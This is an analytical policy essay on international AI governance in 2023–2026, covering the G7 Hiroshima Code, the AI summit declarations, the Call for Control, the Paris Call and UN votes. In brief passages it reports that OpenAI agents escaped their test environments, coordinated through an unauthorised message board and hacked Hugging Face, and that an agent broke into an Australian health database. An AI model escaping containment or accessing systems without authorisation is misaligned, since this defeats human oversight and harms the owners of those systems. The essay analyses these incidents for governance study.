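The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. On 30 October they published eleven Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct, which spells out the principles as actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The United States helped write these texts in the second half of 2023, while its negotiators in Strasbourg were resisting a treaty that would cover private companies. It could accept the G7 texts, though they were addressed to private companies, because no company would have to follow them. The EU, which takes part in the G7 but is not one of its seven members, also agreed to both texts.

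### How the governments reached a common text

The G7 members began with different ideas about regulation. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the EU (including France, Germany and Italy) and Canada as supporters of comprehensive binding rules, and Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as supporters of sector-specific guidance.

The United States, the European Union and Japan each wanted a G7 text that did not contradict what they were doing at home. The American government had just obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI the day the Code appeared, as Cleary Gottlieb's *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* notes. The European Commission was in the final stage of negotiating the AI Act and needed the Code to be compatible with it. *G7 leaders’ breakthrough on regulating artificial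 intelligence complements EU initiative* (Dinneny, 2023) reported that the Commission welcomed the Code. Japan also favoured guidance, but as chair it needed a result before its presidency ended in December.

Japan got a G7 agreement quickly. Ministers announced on 7 September that they would write principles and a code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*, and the leaders approved both less than eight weeks later. On 1 December ministers endorsed them as part of the Comprehensive Policy Framework (CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*). In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo stressed that the framework had taken only seven months. By comparison, the committee in Strasbourg took 21 months to draft its treaty.

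The governments could also start from an existing list of eight commitments, which seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made to the White House in July 2023. All eight have a close counterpart in the Code.

| Action in the Code of Conduct | Counterpart in the White House commitments |
|---|---|
| Identify, test for and reduce risks before and after release | Yes |
| Find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release | Yes |
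| Publish what a system can and cannot do | Yes |
| Share information and report incidents | Yes |
| Adopt and disclose risk-management policies | No |
| Protect models against theft, including by insiders | Yes |
| Label AI-generated content | Yes |
| Research safety and social risks | Yes |
| Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | Yes |
| Develop and adopt international technical standards | No |
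| Protect personal data and intellectual property | No |

The actions without an American counterpart concern subjects on which the EU already had rules or was about to adopt them. The governments have not published their drafts, so any account of who asked for what is a guess, but the pattern fits a deal in which the Americans supplied most of the list and other members added to it.

### The clauses that let each government go its own way

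The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes itself in its first paragraph as "voluntary guidance". It also allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions it lists.

This clause helped the negotiators by letting each government implement the Code in its own way. The EU can turn an action into a legal duty with fines, the United States can leave it to the companies, and Japan can write guidelines. For example, a company that trains a model above the AI Act's threshold must test it for systemic risks or face a fine in Europe, but elsewhere it can decide for itself how much testing is enough. The Code treats all of these approaches as implementation, so no government can be in breach of it.

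Companies should also follow the actions "in line with a risk-based approach". CSIS had warned policymakers to use that term carefully, because in the AI Act it means sorting systems into four legal categories. Governments without such categories use it more loosely. All of them could agree to the phrase because it didn't commit them to a single meaning.

The negotiators still linked the actions to law by asking companies to follow them while governments develop more lasting and detailed rules. The G7 also promised to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, on ways to monitor what companies do.

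### What companies report to the OECD

The monitoring takes the form of a questionnaire, the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which opened in February 2025. Developers describe in their own words how they apply the Code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Companies that don't respond face no penalty. The first version covered seven themes: identifying risks; managing risks and securing models; transparency; internal governance; content labelling; safety research; and work that benefits society.

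According to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 19 organisations answered in the first round, published in April 2025, and 31 answered the revised version, published on 2 October 2026. Each round included seven Japanese organisations, so the increase came from outside Japan.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 of the first reporters. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which build many of the most capable models, along with the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and a preparatory school. The list does not include Meta, Amazon, Mistral, xAI or any Chinese developer, though some of them may be among the 31.

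Amazon and Mistral did sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, probably because it helps them show that they comply with a law. Filing a Hiroshima report can at most improve a company's reputation.

The format makes the reports hard to compare. A frontier laboratory and a school answer the same questions, and each chooses how much detail to give. Two companies that both describe "testing for dangerous capabilities" may mean very different tests and thresholds. The G7's digital ministers seem to recognize the problem. In their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, they commended the revised framework but planned talks on making companies' and governments' risk assessment methods easier to compare (G7, 2026).

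### What survived the changes of government

When the seven leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, all but France's Emmanuel Macron and Italy's Giorgia Meloni had taken office since the Code appeared. Donald Trump left early, and Canada published a chair's summary instead of a joint communiqué, according to Euronews (2026).

The leaders did agree on a joint statement called *AI for Prosperity*. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 47 commitments in it, over a third of the summit's total, and found that only eight recognised any risk. The group describes this as a deliberate shift from the 2018 summit at Charlevoix, which had emphasised the risks.

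Members mostly keep such promises. A later tally by the G7 Research Group (2026) put compliance with the G7's AI commitments at 74% overall and 76% for the United States. For the Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology, the figures were 91% and 84%. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned, high compliance may only mean that the promises required little. A government that already wants its companies to adopt AI can easily keep a promise to encourage them.

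The G7's joint texts continued to mention the Hiroshima process, but the language around it changed. The 2023 Code aimed at "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The ministers' declaration of May 2026 uses the phrase "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", and its section on risk is titled "Promoting Secure AI". It lists design flaws, weak cybersecurity and misuse by malicious actors, including for chemical and biological attacks, but not humans losing control of AI systems. The ministers "acknowledge" the Hiroshima process but attach no new duties to it.

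AFP reported in *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (Dawn, 2026) that some of this was hard to get. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said it would be "highly ambitious" to expect firm action from Washington on AI's energy use, and she considered it a success that the US recognized the subject needed discussion.

Consensus may have helped the Code outlast Biden's presidency, since any member could have vetoed its removal. But that protection was hardly tested, because an unsympathetic government loses almost nothing by leaving a voluntary text in place.

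### Access to American models at Evian

In the week before the Evian summit of 15 to 17 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic on national security grounds to bar foreigners from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered non-Americans inside and outside the United States, and Anthropic had to suspend the models for all customers, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

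This changed what the other members needed from Washington. In 2023 the Europeans had wanted room for their own law, and now they also feared losing access to the technology. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, said the episode showed how vulnerable Europe or Canada would be if someone cut them off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Dublin that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI".

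The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme as a way around the order. Selected countries or companies outside the United States would get access to the advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Macron planned to press for European access and had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

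At a working lunch on the last day, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Carney agreed with the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum on testing. Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on chip trade, and to exclude China, according to a source quoted in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

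Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) that common standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", and that the United States would lead the process. A government that wanted the models would then have a strong reason to accept the standards, whoever had written them. This is the kind of side-payment Underdal thought could move a reluctant state, except that here the state with the models would be offering access to get the others to follow its lead.

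The companies stood to gain from the plan because one set of rules is cheaper for them than several. Governments would also have gained, but they put little of the plan in writing. In his closing remarks, Macron listed nine statements that the G7 leaders had adopted unanimously, none of them devoted to AI (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026)). The leaders' statement on economic growth has one paragraph on frontier models, in which they ask finance ministers and central banks to discuss the risks and cyber experts to share more information (*Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026)). They issued no joint declaration on access to AI (DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026)).

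Macron nevertheless announced that several democracies would build a platform to set common standards. He said this was "exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would finalise the work in September. The leaders may well have agreed to it over lunch, but the only evidence is Macron's account.

### A chair's statement in October

On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Carney had suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

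The digital ministers' online meeting on 20 October had a more modest result, a statement on the security of frontier AI models that France issued as chair. 春夏冬, working from the Japanese government's provisional translation, reports that it covers cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. The statement also describes a need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents.

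Four G7 groups deal with parts of this subject: a digital and technology group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a cyber expert group of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, and the Ise-Shima cyber group under the foreign ministries. None of them coordinates the others. The statement therefore mentions a dedicated high-level group that could link them, including when a serious problem with a frontier model develops quickly. Members did not decide to create this group, which was one of several options they "were able to consider". It would do much less than Solomon's board, because it would not test anything.

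How far a G7 text commits its members also depends on its form. Ministers write a joint declaration as "we", and each government must accept every sentence before publication. The digital ministers issued one in May, and the foreign ministers issued another in November (G7, 2026). A chair's statement is the host's report of a meeting. The other members usually see it before publication, but it does not commit them, and a government can later say it never agreed to a particular passage. The October text attributes even the claim that the risks of frontier AI are global by nature to the French presidency alone.

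A chair may choose this form because a member refused to sign a joint text, or because nobody thought a short online meeting justified weeks of drafting. Nobody has made the negotiations public. The first explanation seems more likely, since the same ministers had agreed on a joint text on AI in May and the October statement goes further by mentioning loss of control, which the May declaration leaves out. But incidents over the summer, such as the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, could also explain the addition.

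In the chair's statement, the host can describe more risks and suggest more ideas than the least willing member would endorse, but no other government has promised anything.

### A lowest common denominator or a floor for law

Sceptics have a good case on the content of the Code. Most of it repeats what companies had already promised the White House, and the clause on "unique approaches" released governments from doing anything further. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024), an early commentary from the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the sceptical view in its title. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes the same objection to the plan from the Evian lunch, arguing that voluntary compliance makes the result "only a suggestion, not a standard".

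Governments may also use a weak text to argue against a stronger one. Less than three weeks after the G7 published the Code, a paper by France, Germany and Italy called for codes in place of binding rules for foundation models, and suggested that these codes could follow the Hiroshima principles. The three countries lost that argument in Brussels, but a government with no law under negotiation could make it more easily.

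Defenders see the Code as a common base on which each country can build. Mangin, for example, presents the process as a way to connect countries with different regulatory traditions. The AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to take international approaches into account when it organises codes of practice. This is weak evidence for their view, because the EU had drafted its law before the Code existed and would have passed it anyway. Japan's 2025 AI law is a better test because it came later. It directs the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, but it contains no fines.

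Brookings offers a more encouraging precedent in the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignored the standards came to risk being blacklisted, which would hurt them in financial markets. Its other example, the Basel Committee on banking, is less apt because central bank governors from a larger group of countries founded it in 1974. The comparison with the task force is limited because the G7 could press other countries to follow the money laundering standards when those countries needed access to its banks. An enforceable version of the Hiroshima Code would mainly constrain companies in the United States, which is itself a G7 member and controls the access that other countries want.

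The defenders have a stronger case on the institutions than on the rules. By August 2026 the Friends Group, for countries that support the spirit of the process, had 69 countries and the EU. More companies report each round, and the October statement listed the reporting framework among the existing work that members could use. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published three weeks later, also cites the process. 春夏冬 points out that Japan gains from this because it already helps to run the existing framework, whereas a new organisation would open a contest over its design and leadership.

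If the G7 wanted to make the Code more binding, the easiest first step would probably be to require the largest developers to file a report and let the OECD check it. Any member can block that within the G7, but the clause on "unique approaches" would let each member impose it at home without the others' agreement. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and will then choose whether to press the high-level group for a decision.

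## AI summit declarations from Bletchley to the Paris Call

Governments can decline to sign a summit declaration, but they cannot veto it. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India each hosted an AI summit that ended in a declaration, and many of the same states decided four times whether to sign. The four summits are close to a repeated test of the prediction that shallower texts gain signatures, although the host and the guest list changed each time along with the wording.

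| Summit | Signatories | US | China | UK | Strongest commitment on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and will study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement); 10 countries and the EU (leaders' declaration) | Yes | No | Yes | Ministers will work with companies on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards |
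| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | None; signatories note the companies' earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | None; signatories call security important and point to voluntary measures by industry |

At Bletchley, governments acknowledged much of the danger from AI but made few commitments to address it. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and accepted that developers might fail to keep a model in line with human intentions. They promised research, more meetings and national policies that could differ by country, so China and the United States could both sign without changing anything at home.

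Ministers went further in Seoul, describing two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying itself. They also promised to prepare proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

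Sixteen companies signed a separate text in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. One signatory was Zhipu AI of Beijing, so a Chinese developer accepted the idea of thresholds although its government had not.

### The refusals in Paris

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. The declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, covered access for poorer countries, energy use, jobs and the coordination of AI governance. It addressed frontier risk only in a passage praising the two earlier summits, and it omitted the proposals on thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

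The American delegation published no list of objections, and the nearest thing to an explanation is JD Vance's speech at the summit, three weeks after he became vice-president. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, complained about foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, and cautioned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In the same weeks the Trump administration was ending diversity programmes and leaving the Paris climate agreement, so it was unlikely to sign a text with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, whatever the rest contained.

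The British government's stated reason was almost the opposite. A spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little attention to the harder questions of national security. When asked whether Britain was following Washington, Downing Street said it was not aware of the American reasons. Sceptics had reason to doubt this account, because Keir Starmer's government was then working hard on its relations with Trump. But three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern about national security.

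By their own accounts, Britain refused to sign the declaration because it was too weak, and the United States refused because it was too intrusive. The French hosts could hardly have satisfied both by making the text stronger or weaker overall. They had cut the content on frontier risk, which Britain cared about, and added subjects that the new American government disliked.

### Why New Delhi drew more names

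The United States and Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year after declining to sign in Paris. Trump and Starmer were still in office, so a change of government cannot explain the shift. India focused its declaration on skills, science, access to computing and economic growth, and described the initiatives it launched as voluntary and non-binding. On security, the signatories stressed industry-led measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still signed, so it evidently did not regard the declaration as a step towards global governance.

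Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi declaration addressed national security no more than the Paris one had, so by the standard Britain set in 2025, it should have refused again. The reason it gave in Paris may not have been its whole reason, or staying out may have looked less attractive once the United States had joined.

Most of the other new signatories found the text easy to accept. It promised developing countries help with skills and computing and required nothing in return, and the host had close ties to many of them. Paris and New Delhi each drew delegations from more than 100 countries, so higher attendance alone does not explain the rise from about 60 signatories to 86.

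### The Call for Control

Events in the summer of 2026 brought frontier risk back onto the agenda. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which cites a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI. Three initiatives followed within four months.

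| | Call for Control, 21 September | Security Council meeting, 23 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Norway and Finland | France | France |
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | None; no text to sign | Nine countries and nine companies by 10 November |
| Evaluation | Mandatory tests before release, with independent evaluators | Company heads proposed common standards | A common framework, with non-sensitive results published in a standard format |
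| Incident reporting | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Speakers proposed a common definition and shared reporting | Signatories see value in sharing information and will explore a mechanism |
| Verification | UN members should explore an institution that could enable it | Anthropic's head proposed systems for states to check what models can do | Named as urgent, with no specific commitment |

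Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call on the eve of the UN General Assembly's annual debate. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. The 22 include Ursula von der Leyen, representing the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan joined. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not.

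The leaders made three demands in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

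The Paris Call was the boldest text on frontier AI that any large group of governments had signed, but it required little of most signatories. Their leaders called for action without promising any of their own by a set date. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Mandatory testing would most affect companies in the United States and China, which had not signed.

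Absence from the list does not prove opposition. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. France soon took the subject to the Security Council, where it asked for much the same things. Both governments may have preferred to lead their own initiatives, though neither has said so.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

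France used its September presidency of the Council to convene a ministerial briefing, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University calls the briefing the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

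Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members. Their proposals were more concrete than most of what the governments said. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new threats. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

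Amodei was in effect proposing to settle for the minimum everyone would accept, on a subject where that minimum is still worth having. A ban on AI-made bioweapons would require little of states that have already renounced such weapons. The hard part would be verifying that companies and states complied, and he listed verification as a separate item.

The most influential governments did not agree. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press, 2026). A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

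*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese state news agency report on a Security Council discussion of AI, says that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and said that any dialogue had to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. The Russian conditions would exclude companies from the dialogue and let any participant block the result.

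A briefing ends without a vote. A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, so Washington could let a resolution on AI through without supporting it, but Trump's and Kratsios's earlier statements gave little reason to expect that. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would instead use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so he would need the agreement of the same three governments there.

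### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, France issued a declaration that companies could sign alongside governments. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four people from research and civil society groups, including Bengio. By the next day Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This later list has nine companies and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI and the civil society names.

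The wording also differed between published versions. In the Canadian version, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French presidency posted its version about an hour later, and its list ends with "verification", as does the Dutch one. Canada may have published an earlier draft. If so, someone added "verification", the most contentious word in the debate, at the last moment, although the sentence contains no commitments.

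The United States, China, Germany, India and the European Commission did not sign the Paris Call, although the Commission and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had backed the Call for Control. Of the 20 countries behind that earlier call, 15 were missing from the Paris list on 10 November. It is unclear how many of them France had asked to sign.

The commitments in Paris vary a good deal in firmness:

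- *Evaluation.* Signatories will set up a common framework for testing and managing the risks of frontier models, and will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They want to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that grew out of the Seoul summit. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
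- *Shutdown.* Developers will build mechanisms to stop the models they control, including during training and internal use. This is the most demanding promise in the text, because it covers a stage that other agreements leave alone. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available.
- *Incident reporting.* Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information on serious ones quickly. They will look into whether a new mechanism would help.
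- *Whistleblowers.* Governments will offer confidential channels for employees who report systemic risks.

Companies and governments also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but a developer in a country whose authorities have done neither has nothing to comply with. The G7's Hiroshima code gave governments similar freedom. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

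For the first time, companies could join a declaration without their government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the United States did not join, so the declaration covered some of the models that no group of governments without the United States can regulate. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

A company's signature is weaker than a state's because the company can withdraw it whenever competition makes it a disadvantage, and its home government can overrule it. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could stop an American developer from giving a French or Canadian laboratory the access it needs for independent evaluation.

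### Do shallower texts gain signatures?

The four summits fit the prediction if we consider only the number of signatories. Seoul's statement was the most specific on frontier risk and had the fewest signatories, while New Delhi's was among the vaguest and had the most. China left when the ministers introduced thresholds and came back when the French removed them. The autumn texts also fit if depth means what signatories themselves promise. Twenty countries endorsed a list of demands on others, while nine endorsed a text that repeatedly used the phrase "we commit" for the signatories' own promises.

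The 2025 Paris summit is an important exception to the prediction that states sign when a text asks little of them. The hosts made the text vaguer on frontier risk and the number of signatories more than doubled, but two of the three states with the most advanced AI safety work refused to sign. If Britain's stated reason were its only reason, the prediction would have failed outright. A more careful version still holds, which is that a state signs when the text asks little of that particular state on the subjects it cares about. This version is harder to test, because an analyst has to know each government's objections beforehand and not infer them from its refusal.

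Other changes between summits could have produced the same pattern. The American government changed between Seoul and Paris, which probably explains the US refusal better than the wording does. Joe Biden's administration had supported both earlier texts, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The guest lists also grew. Britain invited a small group of governments to Bletchley and all of them signed, whereas France and India invited much of the world. Bletchley had the highest share of participants sign, even though its text was the most direct about catastrophe.

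The hosts' aims also shape the declarations. Britain wanted a summit on safety, France wanted investment and a European industry, and India wanted AI to reach poorer countries. Each drafted a text on its own subject, then adjusted the wording to keep the guests it most wanted. A host that expects a refusal may weaken the text in advance. Signatory lists also stay open after publication, as the Paris Call's did, so the number of signatories depends on the date of the count.

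The comparison between Paris and New Delhi controls for most of this. The same American and British governments took part, India helped to lead both meetings, and a similar number of countries attended. The main differences were the text and the year, and both governments refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. This is the best evidence in the series for the prediction, though it rests on two states, and the Trump administration had had a year to work out what it was willing to sign.

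Counting signatories also treats every state as equal, which makes little sense when only a few can build frontier models. The United States and China have both signed two summit declarations, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, and neither text required them to do anything about their own models. The Seoul text came closest to doing so, but China did not sign it. The two governments reached a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents around the time of the Security Council meeting, outside any summit.

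## Votes on AI governance in the UN General Assembly

Most governments had no part in the first international texts on AI. In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of the seven AI initiatives it examined, which included the G7's 2023 ministerial statement and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Most of the 118 were developing countries (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Only seven states had joined all seven. These must have been the G7 members, since one of the initiatives was the G7's own.

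Each of those 118 countries has a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first AI resolutions without a vote, but in November 2026 one of its committees split 79 to 57 over a text that largely endorsed what the Assembly had already agreed.

| Date | Text | Led by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | No vote; 123 co-sponsors |
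| 1 July 2024 | Equal opportunities in AI and help for developing countries | China | No vote; over 140 co-sponsors |
| 26 August 2025 | Creation of a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica | No vote |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | Secretary-General | 117 to 2, 2 abstentions |
| 24 November 2026 | The UN's role in AI discussions | Russia | 79 to 57, 47 abstentions, in committee |

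### Two texts from two rivals

Because any delegation can request a recorded vote, adoption without one suggests that nobody thought an open objection worth the trouble.

The United States led the first resolution. The Assembly called on governments and others to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly also affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, including throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and urged states, companies and researchers to develop ways of regulating the technology. The Morning Star reported that China co-sponsored the resolution. China could accept the demand on human rights because each government decides for itself which of its systems fall short.

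Three months later the United States co-sponsored China's resolution. The South China Morning Post reported that it affirmed "equal opportunities" for all nations in non-military AI and called for cooperation so that developing countries would not fall further behind. It also urged a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China could now quote that phrase against the restrictions, although the resolution was not binding and did not require the United States to lift them.

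The two governments may just have traded favours, although neither said so. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said after the July vote that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody. Developing countries did fairly well out of the rivalry because both sponsors wanted many supporters and included language in their texts on closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

### A panel and a dialogue

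The resolution of August 2025 went beyond general aims and created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The panel's 40 experts publish an annual report that summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The dialogue brings governments, companies and others together once a year for up to two days, with the first meeting set for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027 (CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*).

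Neither body can make rules, and they were only two of the advisory body's seven proposals. The others were a standards exchange, a network for building countries' AI skills, a fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The fund and the skills network would have mattered most to poor countries.

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the statements afterwards give some idea of the bargain. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. It said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected real help with skills and a real role in the new bodies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of companies and civil society in the dialogue.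 Each side could point to something it had wanted, and no country had reason to feel threatened by a two-day annual meeting.

The Trump administration, then seven months into its term, did not ask for a vote on the AI panel. At the same meeting, it did ask for one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. That text passed by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against. The administration was already willing to stand alone in the Assembly, but it did not think the AI panel was worth doing so.

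### Washington calls a vote

The United States had changed its position by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the members of the scientific panel on AI. The American delegate requested a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the members had not been selected transparently (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

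The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Two were American and two Chinese. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Mexico and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the Assembly had held a vote at all.

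Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel and had joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but it objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov. It considered his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on the list of 40 experts as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name. Abstaining let it record its objection without opposing the other 39.

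Supporters also wanted different things from the panel. China wanted it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, and Iran wanted those countries' voices heard. Britain asked its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure.

The American position has been incoherent. The United States led the first AI resolution in 2024, did not object when the Assembly established the panel in 2025, and then objected to its establishment in February 2026. A new president explains the first change but not the second, which happened within one administration. The shift was visible by the autumn of 2025, when the United States voted against a resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before, and warned of "a global governance regime" (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use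 of AI*).

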